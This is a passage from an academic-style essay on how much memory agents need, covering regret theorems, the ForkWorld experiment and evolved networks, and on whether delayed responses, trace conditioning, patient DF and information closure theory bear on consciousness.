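For example, an agent might be certain to reach the bottleneck, where rewards are discounted to 90% of their original value and a bad action loses 0.5. If the permitted shortfall is 0.045, each η is 0.045 / (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1, and the memory distributions must differ by at least 0.8. If the domains are equally common, someone who examined the memory at the bottleneck could identify the domain at least 90% of the time. The memory must therefore contain at least about 0.53 bits about the domain, as much as the rat needed to find the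 food 90% of the time.

In the proof, each bad action loses at least a minimum amount of value, so an agent within the permitted shortfall can't choose bad actions with a probability above η. It therefore chooses an action suited to the first domain with probability at least 1 − η₁ in the first domain and at most η₂ in the second. The observed state and the goal are the same in both cases, so only the memory can produce this difference, and it must differ between the domains at least as much as the actions do.

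A second theorem concerns how much of the domain's rules someone could recover from the memory. It assumes that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a set of extra goals, which depend on what happens one step later. If two histories lead to the same memory state, these estimates are the same, so the rules must predict similar next steps after both. One can therefore work out from the memory alone approximately what each action would do. But this result follows largely from the assumption, because a memory with enough information for these estimates already contains much of a model of the next step. Low regret on the original goals guarantees only that the memory distinguishes domains that call for incompatible actions.

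### The ForkWorld experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in 2026 with a simulated T-junction called ForkWorld. An agent moves along a corridor to a fork, and its goal is the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In the normal domain, the actions "up" and "down" move the agent in those directions, while in the other domain their effects are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals which domain the agent is in.

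The researchers trained each kind of agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated the training eight times. Two kinds were recurrent networks, one of which received its previous action as well as its position. Another kind was not recurrent but received the last three steps. The researchers also trained a network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from the agent's internal activity and action. For comparison, they recorded the error from always guessing the most common next position.

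| Agent | Reached the correct end | Error predicting next position at the fork | Error from guessing the commonest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Three-step window | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, positions only | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |

The 19% overstates what an agent loses by having no memory, because an agent that always chose "up" would reach the correct end half the time. Yamin and colleagues explain that the two domains gave the memoryless network contradictory feedback about the same state, so it often dithered at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out. Training also caused failures in agents that had all the information they needed. A recurrent network given the domain's name succeeded only 78% of the time, compared with 100% for a memoryless network given it.

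The researchers then tried to identify the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, they did no better than chance for any agent that had not received the domain's name. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, accuracy was between 97% and 100% for the three kinds with memory and still 50% for the memoryless one. The agents with memory had learned about the domain by trying an action and seeing which way they moved.

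This illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The theorem compares an agent with the best possible policy for its domain, which would take the correct arm on its first visit. An agent that doesn't know the domain cannot have different memories in the two domains at that point, so by the theorem it can't come close enough to the best policy to meet the regret condition. The successful agents fell short of that standard because they had to use steps to find out which domain they were in.

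The agents also show that the theorem places few requirements on how a memory works. The window stores recent positions and actions as a list, while a recurrent network combines them in activity that it updates at each step. Both can hold the one bit that distinguishes the domains.

### Information stored in a fixed rule

A system can also reflect a lot of information about its environment without remembering anything. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much someone can learn about an environment from the policy that earns the most reward in it.

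Their environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. The agent sees the exact state, and its policy assigns one action to each state. An environment consists of the probabilities with which each action leads from each state to every other, and before learning the policy the observer treats all such environments as equally likely. The reward depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. Under these assumptions, the mutual information between the environment and its optimal policy is exactly

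n log₂ m bits.

With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ possible policies, one for each way of assigning actions to states. If the effects of two actions are swapped in one state of an environment, the optimal policy changes by the same swap. Harwood and colleagues use such swaps to show that every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, and that ties for the best policy occur only in a negligible share. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

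With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy gives 20 bits about the environment. This is far from a complete model, since describing the environment takes 360 independent probabilities. The policy gives the same 20 bits for every reward function of this kind, whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed time, discounted reward or long-run average reward.

These 20 bits do not measure memory as the criterion defines it. The policy's action depends only on the present state, so its history dependence is 0 and it needs only one internal state. The information is in the fixed rule that links states to actions, as it was in the weights of the agents that Martin and colleagues trained to find a goal on a grid.

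The calculation applies equally to a rule that the agent learned by trial and error and to one that an engineer wrote in advance. But if the agent learned the rule, then over a period that includes the learning, it carried something forward from its earlier experience. An observer who followed many such agents in different environments from the start would find that their early experiences help to predict their later actions, even when the present state is known. The observer would find no history dependence if recording began after the learning had finished. Harwood and colleagues leave agents with memory, random choice or incomplete observations to future work.

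### Evolved agents

To find out whether a network stores information about the world in the course of a task, an experimenter can look inside it. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* (2013), proposed to measure

I(W_t; M_t | X_t),

where W_t is the condition of the world. This is the information that a network's internal states give about the world beyond what its sensors already give. It is the quantity on the right-hand side of the inequality for the rat. They used simulated evolution to adapt two kinds of network to a task in which the networks had to sort objects, and found that this information increased as the networks adapted.

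Unlike history dependence, the measure requires access to the network's internal states and a choice of which world features to include. It can also count information that never affects what the network does.

*Time, Consciousness, and Mind Uploading* (Choe, Kwon and Chung, 2012) describes a task that makes it easy to see what a network must store. An agent with five range sensors moves left and right at the bottom of a screen to catch two falling balls, one fast and one slow. If it goes for the fast ball first, the slow one often passes out of sensor range, and the agent must then go back for it without sensing it.

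Recurrent networks that evolved on this task caught over 90% of the balls. Feed-forward networks caught only about 50%, as an agent would if it caught one ball each time and lost the other. Choe and colleagues then let feed-forward networks drop markers on the ground and detect them, and these networks also caught over 90%.

While the slow ball is out of range, a successful recurrent network has to store which side the ball is on, so the measure proposed by Marstaller and colleagues can reach 1 bit if both sides are equally likely. The measure is 0 for the feed-forward network with markers, because everything inside the network depends only on its present input, which includes the detected markers. The two networks perform equally well, but their values differ because the markers, like the bit that guided Peshkin and colleagues' cart, are outside the network.

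In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021), Larissa Albantakis compared evolved agents to separate the effects of task and structure. She evolved the agents on two versions of a navigation task, only one of which required associative memory. Separate runs of evolution produced successful agents with different internal wiring, and she compared them on a range of measures related to autonomy. A measure that reflects only the task's demands should differ between the two versions but be similar in all agents that succeed at the same one. A measure that reflects internal structure can also differ between equally successful agents.

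History dependence is a property of input-output behaviour, so any two agents that respond identically in the same surroundings must have the same history dependence, however different their wiring. Equally successful agents can still differ in it, because there may be several ways to succeed. In ForkWorld, an agent's next position wasn't always easier to predict from its internal activity when the agent was more successful. The three-step window agents reached the correct end most often among those that had to work out the domain, but the prediction error was lowest for the recurrent networks that saw only positions.

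Choe and colleagues found a larger difference between equally successful agents in a task where a network moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They studied 127 recurrent networks that had all balanced the pole for at least 5,000 steps. For each one, they trained a learning program to predict its next internal state from a few earlier ones. The networks ranged gradually from those with smooth, repeating activity that was easy to predict to those with tangled activity that took sudden turns.

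This predictability didn't follow from success on the original task, which was the only thing evolution had selected for. Choe and colleagues then made the task harder by tilting the pole further at the start. The ten networks with the most predictable activity largely kept their performance, while the ten with the least predictable activity lost most of theirs.

They concluded that predictable internal activity has a high value in evolution. That would hold only where the harder starts occur, since the original selection accepted both kinds of network. The experiment also leaves the cause of the predictability uncertain. A network that moves the cart smoothly receives smoothly changing inputs, which could make its internal activity predictable without giving it any ability to predict. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could feed the same sequence of inputs to all the networks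 and measure the predictability again.

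## Delayed responses as evidence of consciousness

A cart whose direction depends on one stored bit gives little reason to think it is conscious. However, some neuroscientists believe that people must be aware of a stimulus to respond to it after it has gone. If they are right, a delayed response might be evidence of consciousness as well as of a stored state.

### The information generation hypothesis

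Kanai and colleagues start from tasks in which the present stimulus does not determine the right response. A person may have to use a tone that stopped a second ago, or the likely result of an action they are considering. Experiments suggest that people need awareness for such tasks, which all require the brain to represent something other than what the senses are delivering at that moment. Kanai and colleagues conclude that a function of consciousness is to produce such representations, and they call this information generation.

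Kanai and colleagues illustrate the process with the variational autoencoder, which pairs two neural networks: an encoder that compresses a picture into a few numbers, and a decoder that expands those numbers back into a picture. After training, the decoder can also start from numbers that no picture produced and draw a face that nobody has seen. They tentatively match the decoder to predictions that pass from the brain's higher areas down to its sensory ones. On this view, ordinary sight also comes from such predictions, but it is more vivid than imagination because signals from the eyes let the brain fill in finer detail.

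In the weak version of the hypothesis, a system must generate information to perform the tasks that depend on consciousness, so success at one of these tasks is an indicator of consciousness. In the strong version, generating information is enough to make a system conscious, even if it is a machine that is simple to build. Kanai and colleagues admit that readers may find this unlikely but leave open the possibility that a variational autoencoder is conscious.

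History dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for generating information in this sense. A variational autoencoder generates information but is a reactive system. Its output depends on the current picture or on newly drawn random numbers, and it keeps nothing for the next picture. The strong version would therefore allow a system with only one internal state to be conscious. The lamp with the push switch stores one bit but has no model with which to generate information.

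Kanai and colleagues also argue that consciousness requires much more than behaviour that depends on the past. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between Skinnerian creatures, which repeat actions that have brought rewards, and Popperian creatures, which simulate actions internally before choosing one. A Skinnerian creature's behaviour depends on its past, but in their account consciousness appears only with Popperian creatures.

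### Conditioning across a gap

Much of the evidence linking delays to awareness comes from eyeblink conditioning. A person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye, and after enough repetitions begins to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, so there is no gap between them despite the name. In trace conditioning, the tone stops before the puff, usually by 300 to 1,500 milliseconds, according to *Effects of OEF/OIF-Related Physical and Emotional Co-Morbidities on Associative Learning*.

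Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-conditioning and brain systems*, tested four patients with severe amnesia and 48 healthy volunteers. Participants heard two sounds, only one of which signalled a puff of air to the eye, and learning was measured by how much more often they blinked at that sound than at the other. Afterwards, they answered true-or-false questions about whether they had noticed the relationship. None of the patients had noticed it, and they learned both delay tasks but neither trace task. Healthy volunteers learned delay conditioning equally well whether or not they had noticed the relationship, but only those who had noticed it learned trace conditioning. The groups were small, some with seven people or fewer.

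A questionnaire at the end can't show whether awareness or conditioning came first, because someone who has started to blink at one of the sounds may notice the blinking and work out why. In a follow-up, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, Clark and Squire therefore tried to control awareness in four groups. They explained the relationship between the stimuli to two groups before trace conditioning. One of these groups and the two groups without the explanation also did a demanding second task during conditioning. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, Clark and Squire concluded that awareness is critical for trace conditioning but not for delay conditioning. However, the second task doesn't affect only awareness, since it also uses up attention and working memory.

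Peter Lovibond and David Shanks disputed the evidence for unconscious conditioning. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments that used the same procedure as Clark and Squire's group. Only participants who knew the relationship learned to respond differently to the two sounds, whether or not there was a gap. If that result is right, awareness matters for this kind of learning, but the gap does not explain why.

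In Clark and Squire's experiments, "awareness" means knowing that one sound predicts the puff. The volunteers who didn't know this were wide awake and could hear both sounds. So the experiments link trace conditioning to knowledge of a relationship, and a further argument is needed to show whether a patient or an animal is conscious at all.

Awareness may also be a by-product of the learning. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* points out that Clark and Squire did not explain how conscious knowledge would produce the learning, beyond suggesting that the neocortex works with the hippocampus. The hippocampus might both bridge the gap and supply the memory people use to answer the questionnaire. Damage to it would then remove both abilities, as in the amnesic patients, even if neither depended on the other.

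Kanai and colleagues explain why the gap matters by counting the circuits the brain would need to bridge it. When the tone and puff overlap, the brain activity they produce can interact directly. When they don't, the brain has to keep some trace of the tone until the puff arrives, and it can't have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events at every interval. With 50 possible signals, 10 outcomes and 20 gaps, it would need 10,000 circuits. They infer that a person has to select the tone from many other stimuli and form a hypothesis about what it predicts. This is a good argument for a selective, general-purpose store, but it gives no reason why such a store has to be conscious. A computer's memory can hold any signal for any length of time without a separate circuit for each combination.

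Delay conditioning also depends on the past by the formal criterion, because the same tone makes a trained person blink but not an untrained one. Systems that few people would call conscious can learn in this way. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* reports that mammalian spinal cords can learn to associate a cue with a shock. Cats without a midbrain or forebrain slowly learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and relearned when the experimenters swapped the tones. If awareness has a special connection with trace conditioning, the connection is with holding a particular event in mind for a second or so, not with dependence on the past in general.

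### Reflexes and unresponsive patients

The clinical use of reflexes seems to support the hypothesis independently. Under a 2002 guideline by Joseph Giacino and others, which Kanai and colleagues cite, "cognitively mediated behavior" marks a patient as minimally conscious. Clinicians diagnose unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, also known as the vegetative state, in patients who are awake but show only reflexes.

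A doctor who follows the guideline assumes that non-reflexive behaviour goes with consciousness, so the resulting diagnoses can't confirm the link. Kanai and colleagues say only that the clinical definition appeals to an intuition. The doctor also isn't measuring history dependence. A patient who raises a hand while someone holds up a written request to do so is responding to something present, but not by reflex. The knee jerk is a reflex even though it comes after the tap that causes it.

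Trace conditioning can be used to test patients who can't follow instructions. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* describes how Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues paired a tone with a puff of air in minimally conscious and unresponsive patients. How much the patients learned was related to how much their cortex had wasted away, and was a good indicator of recovery. *The Trace Conditional Learning of the Noxious Stimulus in UWS Patients* reports that Bekinschtein's team suggested the patients might have partly preserved conscious processes.

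*Fishnition* treats trace conditioning in the vegetative state as a reason to doubt that the learning requires consciousness. But someone who already believes that trace conditioning requires consciousness could conclude instead that the patients are covertly conscious, so the finding doesn't settle the question. The learning also predicts recovery, but that doesn't settle it either, because patients whose cortex is in better condition could be expected both to learn more and to recover more often.

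Researchers have also reported trace conditioning during sleep and under anaesthesia. These cases are harder to explain by hidden awareness, although sleepers dream and anaesthesia varies in depth. *Fishnition* adds that honeybees and fruit flies succeed at trace conditioning. Some researchers conclude from Clark and Squire's results that these insects are conscious. That inference depends on the assumption that bees bridge the gap between stimuli as people do, for which the human experiments provide no evidence.

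### Patient DF

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known in the literature as DF. It mostly damaged her ventral stream, the visual pathway that people use to recognise objects, and had less effect on her dorsal stream, which guides movements. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* recounts that she flawlessly posted a card through slots at various angles but failed to align the card with them from a distance. She also could not report a slot's angle in words, which suggests that she guided her hand with information she was not aware of.

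Kanai and colleagues write that DF failed at the posting task when someone showed her the slot, turned off the light and made her wait a few seconds before acting. They infer that unconscious systems can guide actions only while the stimulus is present. But the 1994 experiment they cite, by Melvyn Goodale and colleagues, did not involve posting. Hesse and Schenk (2014) report in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream* that participants saw an object, closed their eyes for two seconds and then mimed grasping it, with no object there. DF has trouble miming a grasp even when she can see the object, so her failure may have had nothing to do with the delay.

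Hesse and Schenk then ran the posting task with a delay, which nobody had done before. DF and ten women of similar age held a card in front of a slot that could be at any of four angles. They looked at the slot for 1.5 seconds through goggles that could turn cloudy. In the hardest condition, the goggles then turned cloudy and stayed that way, and the participants posted the card when they heard a sound three seconds later. Each angle came up eight times in random order, and the researchers measured the angle of the card two centimetres before it reached the slot, so that touching the slot could not help.

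After three seconds, DF's errors did not differ significantly from those of the other women, and in the conditions with restricted vision they tended to be smaller than average. But she did far worse than the others when she had to match the slot's angle with the card at one side and the slot in full view, so she had not recovered normal perception of the slot.

The goggles hid the slot throughout the wait and the movement, so only stored information could guide the card to the right angle. Choosing correctly among four equally common angles requires 2 bits, so anyone who reliably turned the card to the right one must have had at least four internal states. DF apparently had them, though she couldn't report or match what she had seen. She may have remembered how to move her hand instead of what the slot looked like, but that is still a delayed response without awareness of the relevant feature.

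Comparing one patient with ten controls can't establish that their abilities are equal, because only a fairly large difference would reach significance. Hesse and Schenk also found that a delay harmed DF's performance in one condition of a second experiment, which replaced the slot with a white bar on a screen. When the goggles hid everything, DF again performed about as well as the controls after a three-second delay. When only the bar disappeared and the screen and room stayed visible, her absolute errors were significantly larger than theirs, and the delay increased her disadvantage.

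Hesse and Schenk argue that healthy people remember where a target was relative to its surroundings, which requires the ventral stream. This advantage disappears when the surroundings are out of sight. That would also explain why DF's movements became inaccurate after a delay in two earlier studies, since the surroundings had stayed visible in both.

Other researchers still think that the dorsal stream has no memory of its own. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* takes DF's difficulties after a delay as evidence that she would need her ventral stream to act on a remembered stimulus. A later review that Schenk co-wrote, *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?* (2018), concludes that this hypothesis is no longer tenable. DF isn't an ideal test case because, as *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports, her cortex is also abnormally thin in part of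 the parietal lobe, outside the ventral stream, and damage there could have contributed to her failures.

Researchers also dispute how well DF acts on things she can see. In *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF* (2012), Schenk argued that she adjusts her grasp to an object's size only when she can feel an object at the end of the movement. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) still treated her as a striking case of action without perception. The white bar experiment bears on this dispute because touching a flat screen gave her no information about the right angle, yet she still did well after a delay during which the goggles hid everything.

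Kanai and colleagues list Hesse and Schenk's experiment as a dissenting result, but it is a more serious problem for their view than that suggests. DF posted the card accurately after the kind of delay that Kanai and colleagues thought unconscious systems could not handle.

### Memory for things that people did not see

Kanai and colleagues also acknowledge early in their article that experiments have found working memory without awareness. Working memory is the short-term store that keeps information available for a task. Yet after discussing DF, they write that maintaining information over time requires consciousness. The two statements are compatible only if the second is limited to information in a flexible and usable form, which is how they phrase the claim elsewhere.

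Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, cites three studies published between 2010 and 2017 as possible cases of working memory without consciousness, and notes that the debate about them continues. In the usual kind of experiment, a picture appears so briefly, or so close in time to another picture, that participants often say they saw nothing. A few seconds later, they answer a question about the picture. If they do better than chance when they report seeing nothing, their answers depend on a past stimulus that they deny being aware of.

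That conclusion faces two obvious objections. Participants may have glimpsed the picture and been too cautious to say so. Or they may have guessed the answer at once and consciously remembered their guess through the delay. Asking a question they can't anticipate makes the second explanation less likely, because they don't know what to guess about until the picture has gone.

*The biological function of consciousness* (Earl, 2014) describes a case with a much shorter delay, in which two researchers used a hammer to hit the point where a light had briefly flashed. During rapid eye movements they were not aware of the flash, but their blows were as fast and accurate as when they saw it. The flash was over before the hammer landed, so the blow depended on a stimulus that was no longer present. A behavioural test of consciousness therefore needs a specified minimum delay, although this case doesn't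 show that people can retain an unseen stimulus for several seconds.

### Koch's delay test

In *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004), the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed delayed responses as a test for consciousness. He starts from what he calls zombie systems, which are sensorimotor systems that work without consciousness. *On the zombie within* (Koch and Crick, 2001) had cited evidence of such systems in the primate brain. According to Koch, they have no short-term memory and so operate only in the present. A zombie system can shake a hand when someone holds it out, but not after a delay.

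Koch proposed a test of consciousness for animals, babies and patients who can't describe their experiences. The subject has to make a choice, such as holding back an instinctive response, after a delay of a few seconds. If it can do this "without extensive learning", he reasoned, it must be using a planning module that in humans is closely linked to consciousness. He also predicted that destroying the neurons responsible for the conscious perception would eliminate the delayed response.

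DF's case is an approximate test of that prediction. She lost most of her ability to perceive the angle of a slot, but she could still act on it after a three-second delay with her surroundings out of sight. Koch could reply that posting a card in a single practised way involves no real choice. That seems fair, but it makes the test depend on choice rather than on the delay.

Cosma Shalizi, who had helped to define causal states, raised a more general objection in a blog post, *Christof Koch, Zombie-Monger* (2003), written before the book came out and based on press accounts and summaries. He pointed out that in the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built machines that could plan. Such machines are finite-state automata, which have a limited number of internal states. In 1967, Patrick Suppes proved that systems that learn only connections between stimuli and responses can acquire the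 behaviour of a finite-state automaton. Shalizi concluded that a zombie in Koch's sense could have a short-term memory, make plans and meet all of Koch's criteria.

Koch partly answers this by accepting that the test may not work for machines. He thinks that the more similar an animal is to humans in evolution, behaviour and structure, the more reason people have to attribute feelings to it. Machines differ so much in design and origin that this reasoning loses its force. But he also recommends the test for flies, whose brains differ greatly from human ones, and a fly might have evolved its own unconscious store. The argument for flies would have to rest mostly on their similarity to humans.

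His condition about learning has a related weakness. It is meant to exclude a habit that an animal builds up through long training, but it doesn't exclude an ability that evolution or an engineer has built in, which needs no training.

The evidence from conditioning was also less settled than the test required. *Working memory and fear conditioning* (Carter, Hofstötter and colleagues, 2003), which Koch co-wrote, described the role of attention and awareness in trace conditioning as still debated.

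### Wiese's reply

Wiese mainly objects to inferring from the tasks that information generation is sufficient for consciousness. He grants that non-reflexive behaviour seems to require information generation and, at least in people, consciousness. But these claims don't settle how information generation and consciousness are related. Every whale is a mammal and lives in the sea, but it doesn't follow that all mammals live in the sea or that all sea creatures are mammals. Similarly, some systems might generate information without being conscious, and others might be conscious without generating information.

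He thinks the first of these possibilities is real. Unconscious working memory, if it exists, would be an example. He also thinks the claim that consciousness is information generation is almost empty, because there are so many ways to generate information. Having a colour is necessary but not sufficient for being blue. Similarly, a particular way of generating information might be sufficient for consciousness even though generating information in general is not. Wiese suggests that any serious account must include a connection to possible action, and a variational autoencoder can't act.

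Wiese largely agrees with Kanai and colleagues that information generation is necessary for consciousness. He proposes to treat it as a "minimal unifying model", a general description of at least one necessary feature of consciousness that many existing theories share. Researchers could then make the description more specific in different ways and derive predictions from each version. He limits his claim to experience with structured contents, such as seeing a room with chairs in it, and makes an exception for minimal phenomenal experience, a possible kind of awareness without any experience of time, space or a self, which might occur in dreamless sleep.

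The logical point is right, and it rules out inferring the strong version directly from the experiments. His case for necessity is weaker. He expects assumptions that many theories share to be more reliable than those specific to one theory, but theorists of consciousness draw on many of the same experiments and intuitions, so they can share a mistake. The experiments on trace conditioning and DF that Kanai and colleagues used to support the link are also disputed.

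If information generation is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, a system that passes a delay test may generate information and still not be conscious. Many delay tests can't establish that the system generates information, since a system can retain a bit for any length of time without generating a representation of what it received.

### Excluding a latch

Suppose a light flashes on the left or the right and goes out. Ten seconds later, a bell tells the participant to press the button on the side where it flashed. A one-bit latch can do this perfectly if the left light sets it and the right light clears it. If both sides are equally common, the latch's history dependence is 1 bit, the same as for a person who never made a mistake. Waiting an hour instead of ten seconds would make the task harder for the person but not for the latch.

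An experimenter can make the content more arbitrary by choosing the stimulus from a larger set, such as ten pictures. Naming the picture after a delay requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a one-bit latch can't store enough information. But if each picture always calls for the same one of two buttons, the system can choose the button while the picture is still visible and store only that choice. DF may have done something similar by preparing a movement while she could see the slot.

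To prevent this, the experimenter can withhold the rule until the picture has gone. A rule assigns each of the ten pictures to one of two buttons, so there are 1,024 possible rules. Suppose all ten pictures are equally common, and the experimenter picks a rule at random and displays it after the delay. A system that can store only one bit does best if it divides the pictures into two groups of five, remembers which group the picture was in, and presses the button that is right for most of that group. It will then be right about 69% of the time on average. A system that remembers which picture it saw can always be right, provided it can also read and apply the rule.

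This tests flexible use, which several accounts connect with consciousness. Kanai and colleagues cite V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein, who held that people can use the contents of experience for many open-ended purposes, unlike the input to a reflex. Earl thinks consciousness provides the input to a "flexible response mechanism", which produces responses when automatic ones are inadequate. In his account the mechanism itself works unconsciously, so success at the task is direct evidence of the mechanism but only indirect evidence that its input is conscious.

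A small computer program could also pass by storing the number of the picture and checking it against the rule. The task therefore has to be new to the system, to exclude programs made for it. The experimenter might ask the system to compare two remembered pictures, or to use one as a clue in a new problem. A record of the test can't show whether a task is new, because the relevant training or design came earlier. An experimenter can control what a laboratory mouse has encountered, and can at least study how its species evolved. With a machine, the experimenter has to know what its designers prepared it to do.

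A latch would fail a delayed-response test that required arbitrary content, flexible use and novelty, but a general-purpose program that can store many kinds of input and apply new rules to them could pass. On the strong version of Kanai and colleagues' hypothesis, such a program might be conscious if it generated representations for itself. If we don't assume that version, passing shows only that the program has capable working memory and can follow rules. *Test for consciousness beyond consensus cases* defines a test for consciousness as a method of detecting properties that would justify more confidence that a system is conscious. By that definition, the same delayed response could be some evidence of consciousness in a monkey but very little in the program, because the monkey's brain resembles a human's.

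For animals, testing several abilities could strengthen the evidence. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explores the idea that conscious perception facilitates a cluster of cognitive abilities. Experimenters could use methods that work in people, such as masking one stimulus with another, to try to prevent an animal from consciously perceiving a stimulus. If the animal then lost several of these abilities at once, it would be less plausible that each depended on its own unconscious store. Trace conditioning may not belong in the cluster, though, since *Fishnition* cites evidence that people can learn it from masked stimuli.

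## Theories of consciousness that measure information inside a system

Several theories of consciousness apply information theory to a system's internal states. They measure how much a system's present state reveals about its next state, how much one part reveals about another, or how much the inside reveals about the surroundings. These quantities differ from history dependence, which an observer measures by recording only inputs and outputs, and a device can have a full bit of one quantity and none of another. The internal quantities can't be calculated from behaviour alone, so anyone who uses them must decide which parts of a system to measure and at what scale.

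### Information closure theory

Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, start from the idea that a conscious process determines its own future while also reflecting the world around it. Let M_t be the state of a system and E_t the state of its environment. The information flow from the environment into the system is

J = I(M_{t+1}; E_t | M_t).

The information flow from the environment into a system is the number of bits the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's current state provides. If the flow is zero, the system is informationally closed.

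A pendulum sealed in a vacuum may be closed only because it has nothing to do with its surroundings. To exclude such trivial cases, Chang and colleagues use a measure that Nils Bertschinger and others introduced in 2006, called non-trivial informational closure:

N = I(M_{t+1}; E_t) − I(M_{t+1}; E_t | M_t).

The environment must give information about the system's next state, but the system's present state must already contain that information. In partial information decomposition, N is the redundant information that the system and environment each give about the system's next state, minus the synergistic information that they give only together, so N can be negative.

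For the lamp with the push switch, let M_t be the latch's position before the visitor chooses whether to press, and let E_t be that choice. When coin tosses decide the presses, the choice alone gives 0 bits about the latch's next position, but it gives 1 bit if the present position is known. The flow is therefore 1 bit and N is −1 bit. By this theory the lamp is not conscious, even though it has a full bit of history dependence.

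Chang and colleagues also want to explain why people don't experience the activity of single neurons. A neuron fires erratically, but its average rate, or the combined activity of a large group, is steadier. Both are coarse-grainings, descriptions that treat many detailed states as one.

A process can be closed under one coarse-graining and not under another. Suppose a wheel turns through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, one step at a time, from a random start. An observer who records only whether the position is odd or even sees the two alternate, so learning the exact position would not improve the next prediction. An observer who records only whether the wheel is in the first half of its cycle (1 or 2) or the second half (3 or 4) can't tell from the current half which half comes next, and learning the exact position would add 1 bit of information about it. Only the odd-even description is closed,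 because closure requires the present high-level state to be "as predictive" of the next one as the present underlying state is (*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, 2014).

The full hypothesis is that a process is conscious if and only if it is closed with respect to the detailed state of the whole universe, including the neurons it summarises, and has positive non-trivial closure, N, with respect to its environment. The process's state at each moment is the content of consciousness, and N is the level of consciousness.

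N is zero for the universe as a whole, which has no environment, and for a description so coarse that it has only one value. It can be higher at scales in between, and Chang and colleagues place human consciousness at such an intermediate scale. They admit that finding the right coarse-graining among infinitely many candidates is a major challenge. They know of only two studies that measured relevant properties in nervous tissue, both in the salamander retina. Large groups of cells there carried information about future stimuli and about their own future activity. This shows that nervous tissue can have something like the required property, but it does little to show that the property accompanies consciousness, unless the retina is itself conscious.

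Chang and colleagues also apply the theory to reflexes, in which they say the environment sets the internal state that triggers the action, overriding the influence of that state's own past. If the stimulus is unpredictable, information about the environment greatly improves any prediction of the internal state, so under the theory the process isn't closed and isn't conscious. They give the same explanation for practised skills and for blindsight, in which patients respond to things they report not seeing. Planning and imagination, by contrast, need a process that can continue without new input.

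This resembles the informal contrast between reflexes and non-reflexive behaviour, but it applies to an internal process rather than to behaviour. A delayed response therefore doesn't show that the theory's conditions hold, because the system could keep the stimulus in a store that is not closed or that has no lasting relation to the environment. For the same reason, DF's accurate posting three seconds after losing sight of the slot does not refute the theory, though it is hard to reconcile with explaining her abilities as a direct mapping from stimulus to response.

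### The copier and the oscillator

The account of reflexes depends on the stimulus being unpredictable. If a machine taps a knee in a perfect rhythm, the present state of the knee's reflex circuit can be enough to predict its next state.

Suppose the world alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and a coin toss decides its first value. A copier takes the world's value from one step earlier. An oscillator has no sensor and alternates on its own, but someone has started it so that it always matches the copier.

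The world's present value determines the next value of both systems, so I(M_{t+1}; E_t) is 1 bit. Each system's own present value also determines its next value, so the world adds no information and the flow is 0. N is 1 bit for both the copier and the oscillator. Both are also closed with respect to the world and system together, because nothing is left to predict. The theory therefore implies that they are equally conscious, with the same content at every moment.

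Chang and colleagues recognise that the same score can have different causes. They distinguish modelling, in which a system's own state drives its next state in step with the environment, from passive adaptation, in which the environment drives it. The oscillator is a very simple case of modelling, while the copier adapts passively. But they don't use this distinction to exclude the copier, and they accept that a passive system with deterministic sensors can be closed and that some purely feed-forward networks could therefore be conscious.

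Their main reply is that such cases are rare, because real sensors are noisy and reveal only part of the world. Suppose the copier misreads the world one time in ten. The world then gives about 0.53 bits about the copier's next value, of which about 0.21 bits are missing from the copier's present value. This flow of 0.21 bits means the copier is no longer closed, while the oscillator still scores 1 bit with no flow.

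Hiding part of the world can have a larger effect. If the world is the four-position wheel and a sensor shows only which half of its cycle the wheel is in, a system that copies the sensor has an N of 0. A second wheel turning in step with the first has an N of 2 bits. Chang and colleagues argue more generally that modelling can score higher than copying when the environment is more predictable than the observations it produces.

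This makes it plausible that systems with high scores in complicated surroundings are usually models. The original problem remains, because adding noise or hiding part of the world changes the example. In the alternating world, the copier and the oscillator produce identical records, so no quantity calculated from those records can distinguish them.

Recalculating N with random inputs would not help either. An experimenter who replaced the alternating world with coin tosses would see that only the copier follows them. But the oscillator would no longer reflect anything outside itself, so its score would also fall to zero. The table compares the measures for both devices and the lamp. Each device displays its state, and the oscillator's starting value is random.

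| Device and inputs | History dependence | Information flow | Non-trivial closure | Information the present state gives about the next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier, alternating world | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Oscillator, alternating world | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copier, coin tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Oscillator, coin tosses | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
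| Lamp with push switch, coin tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0 bits |

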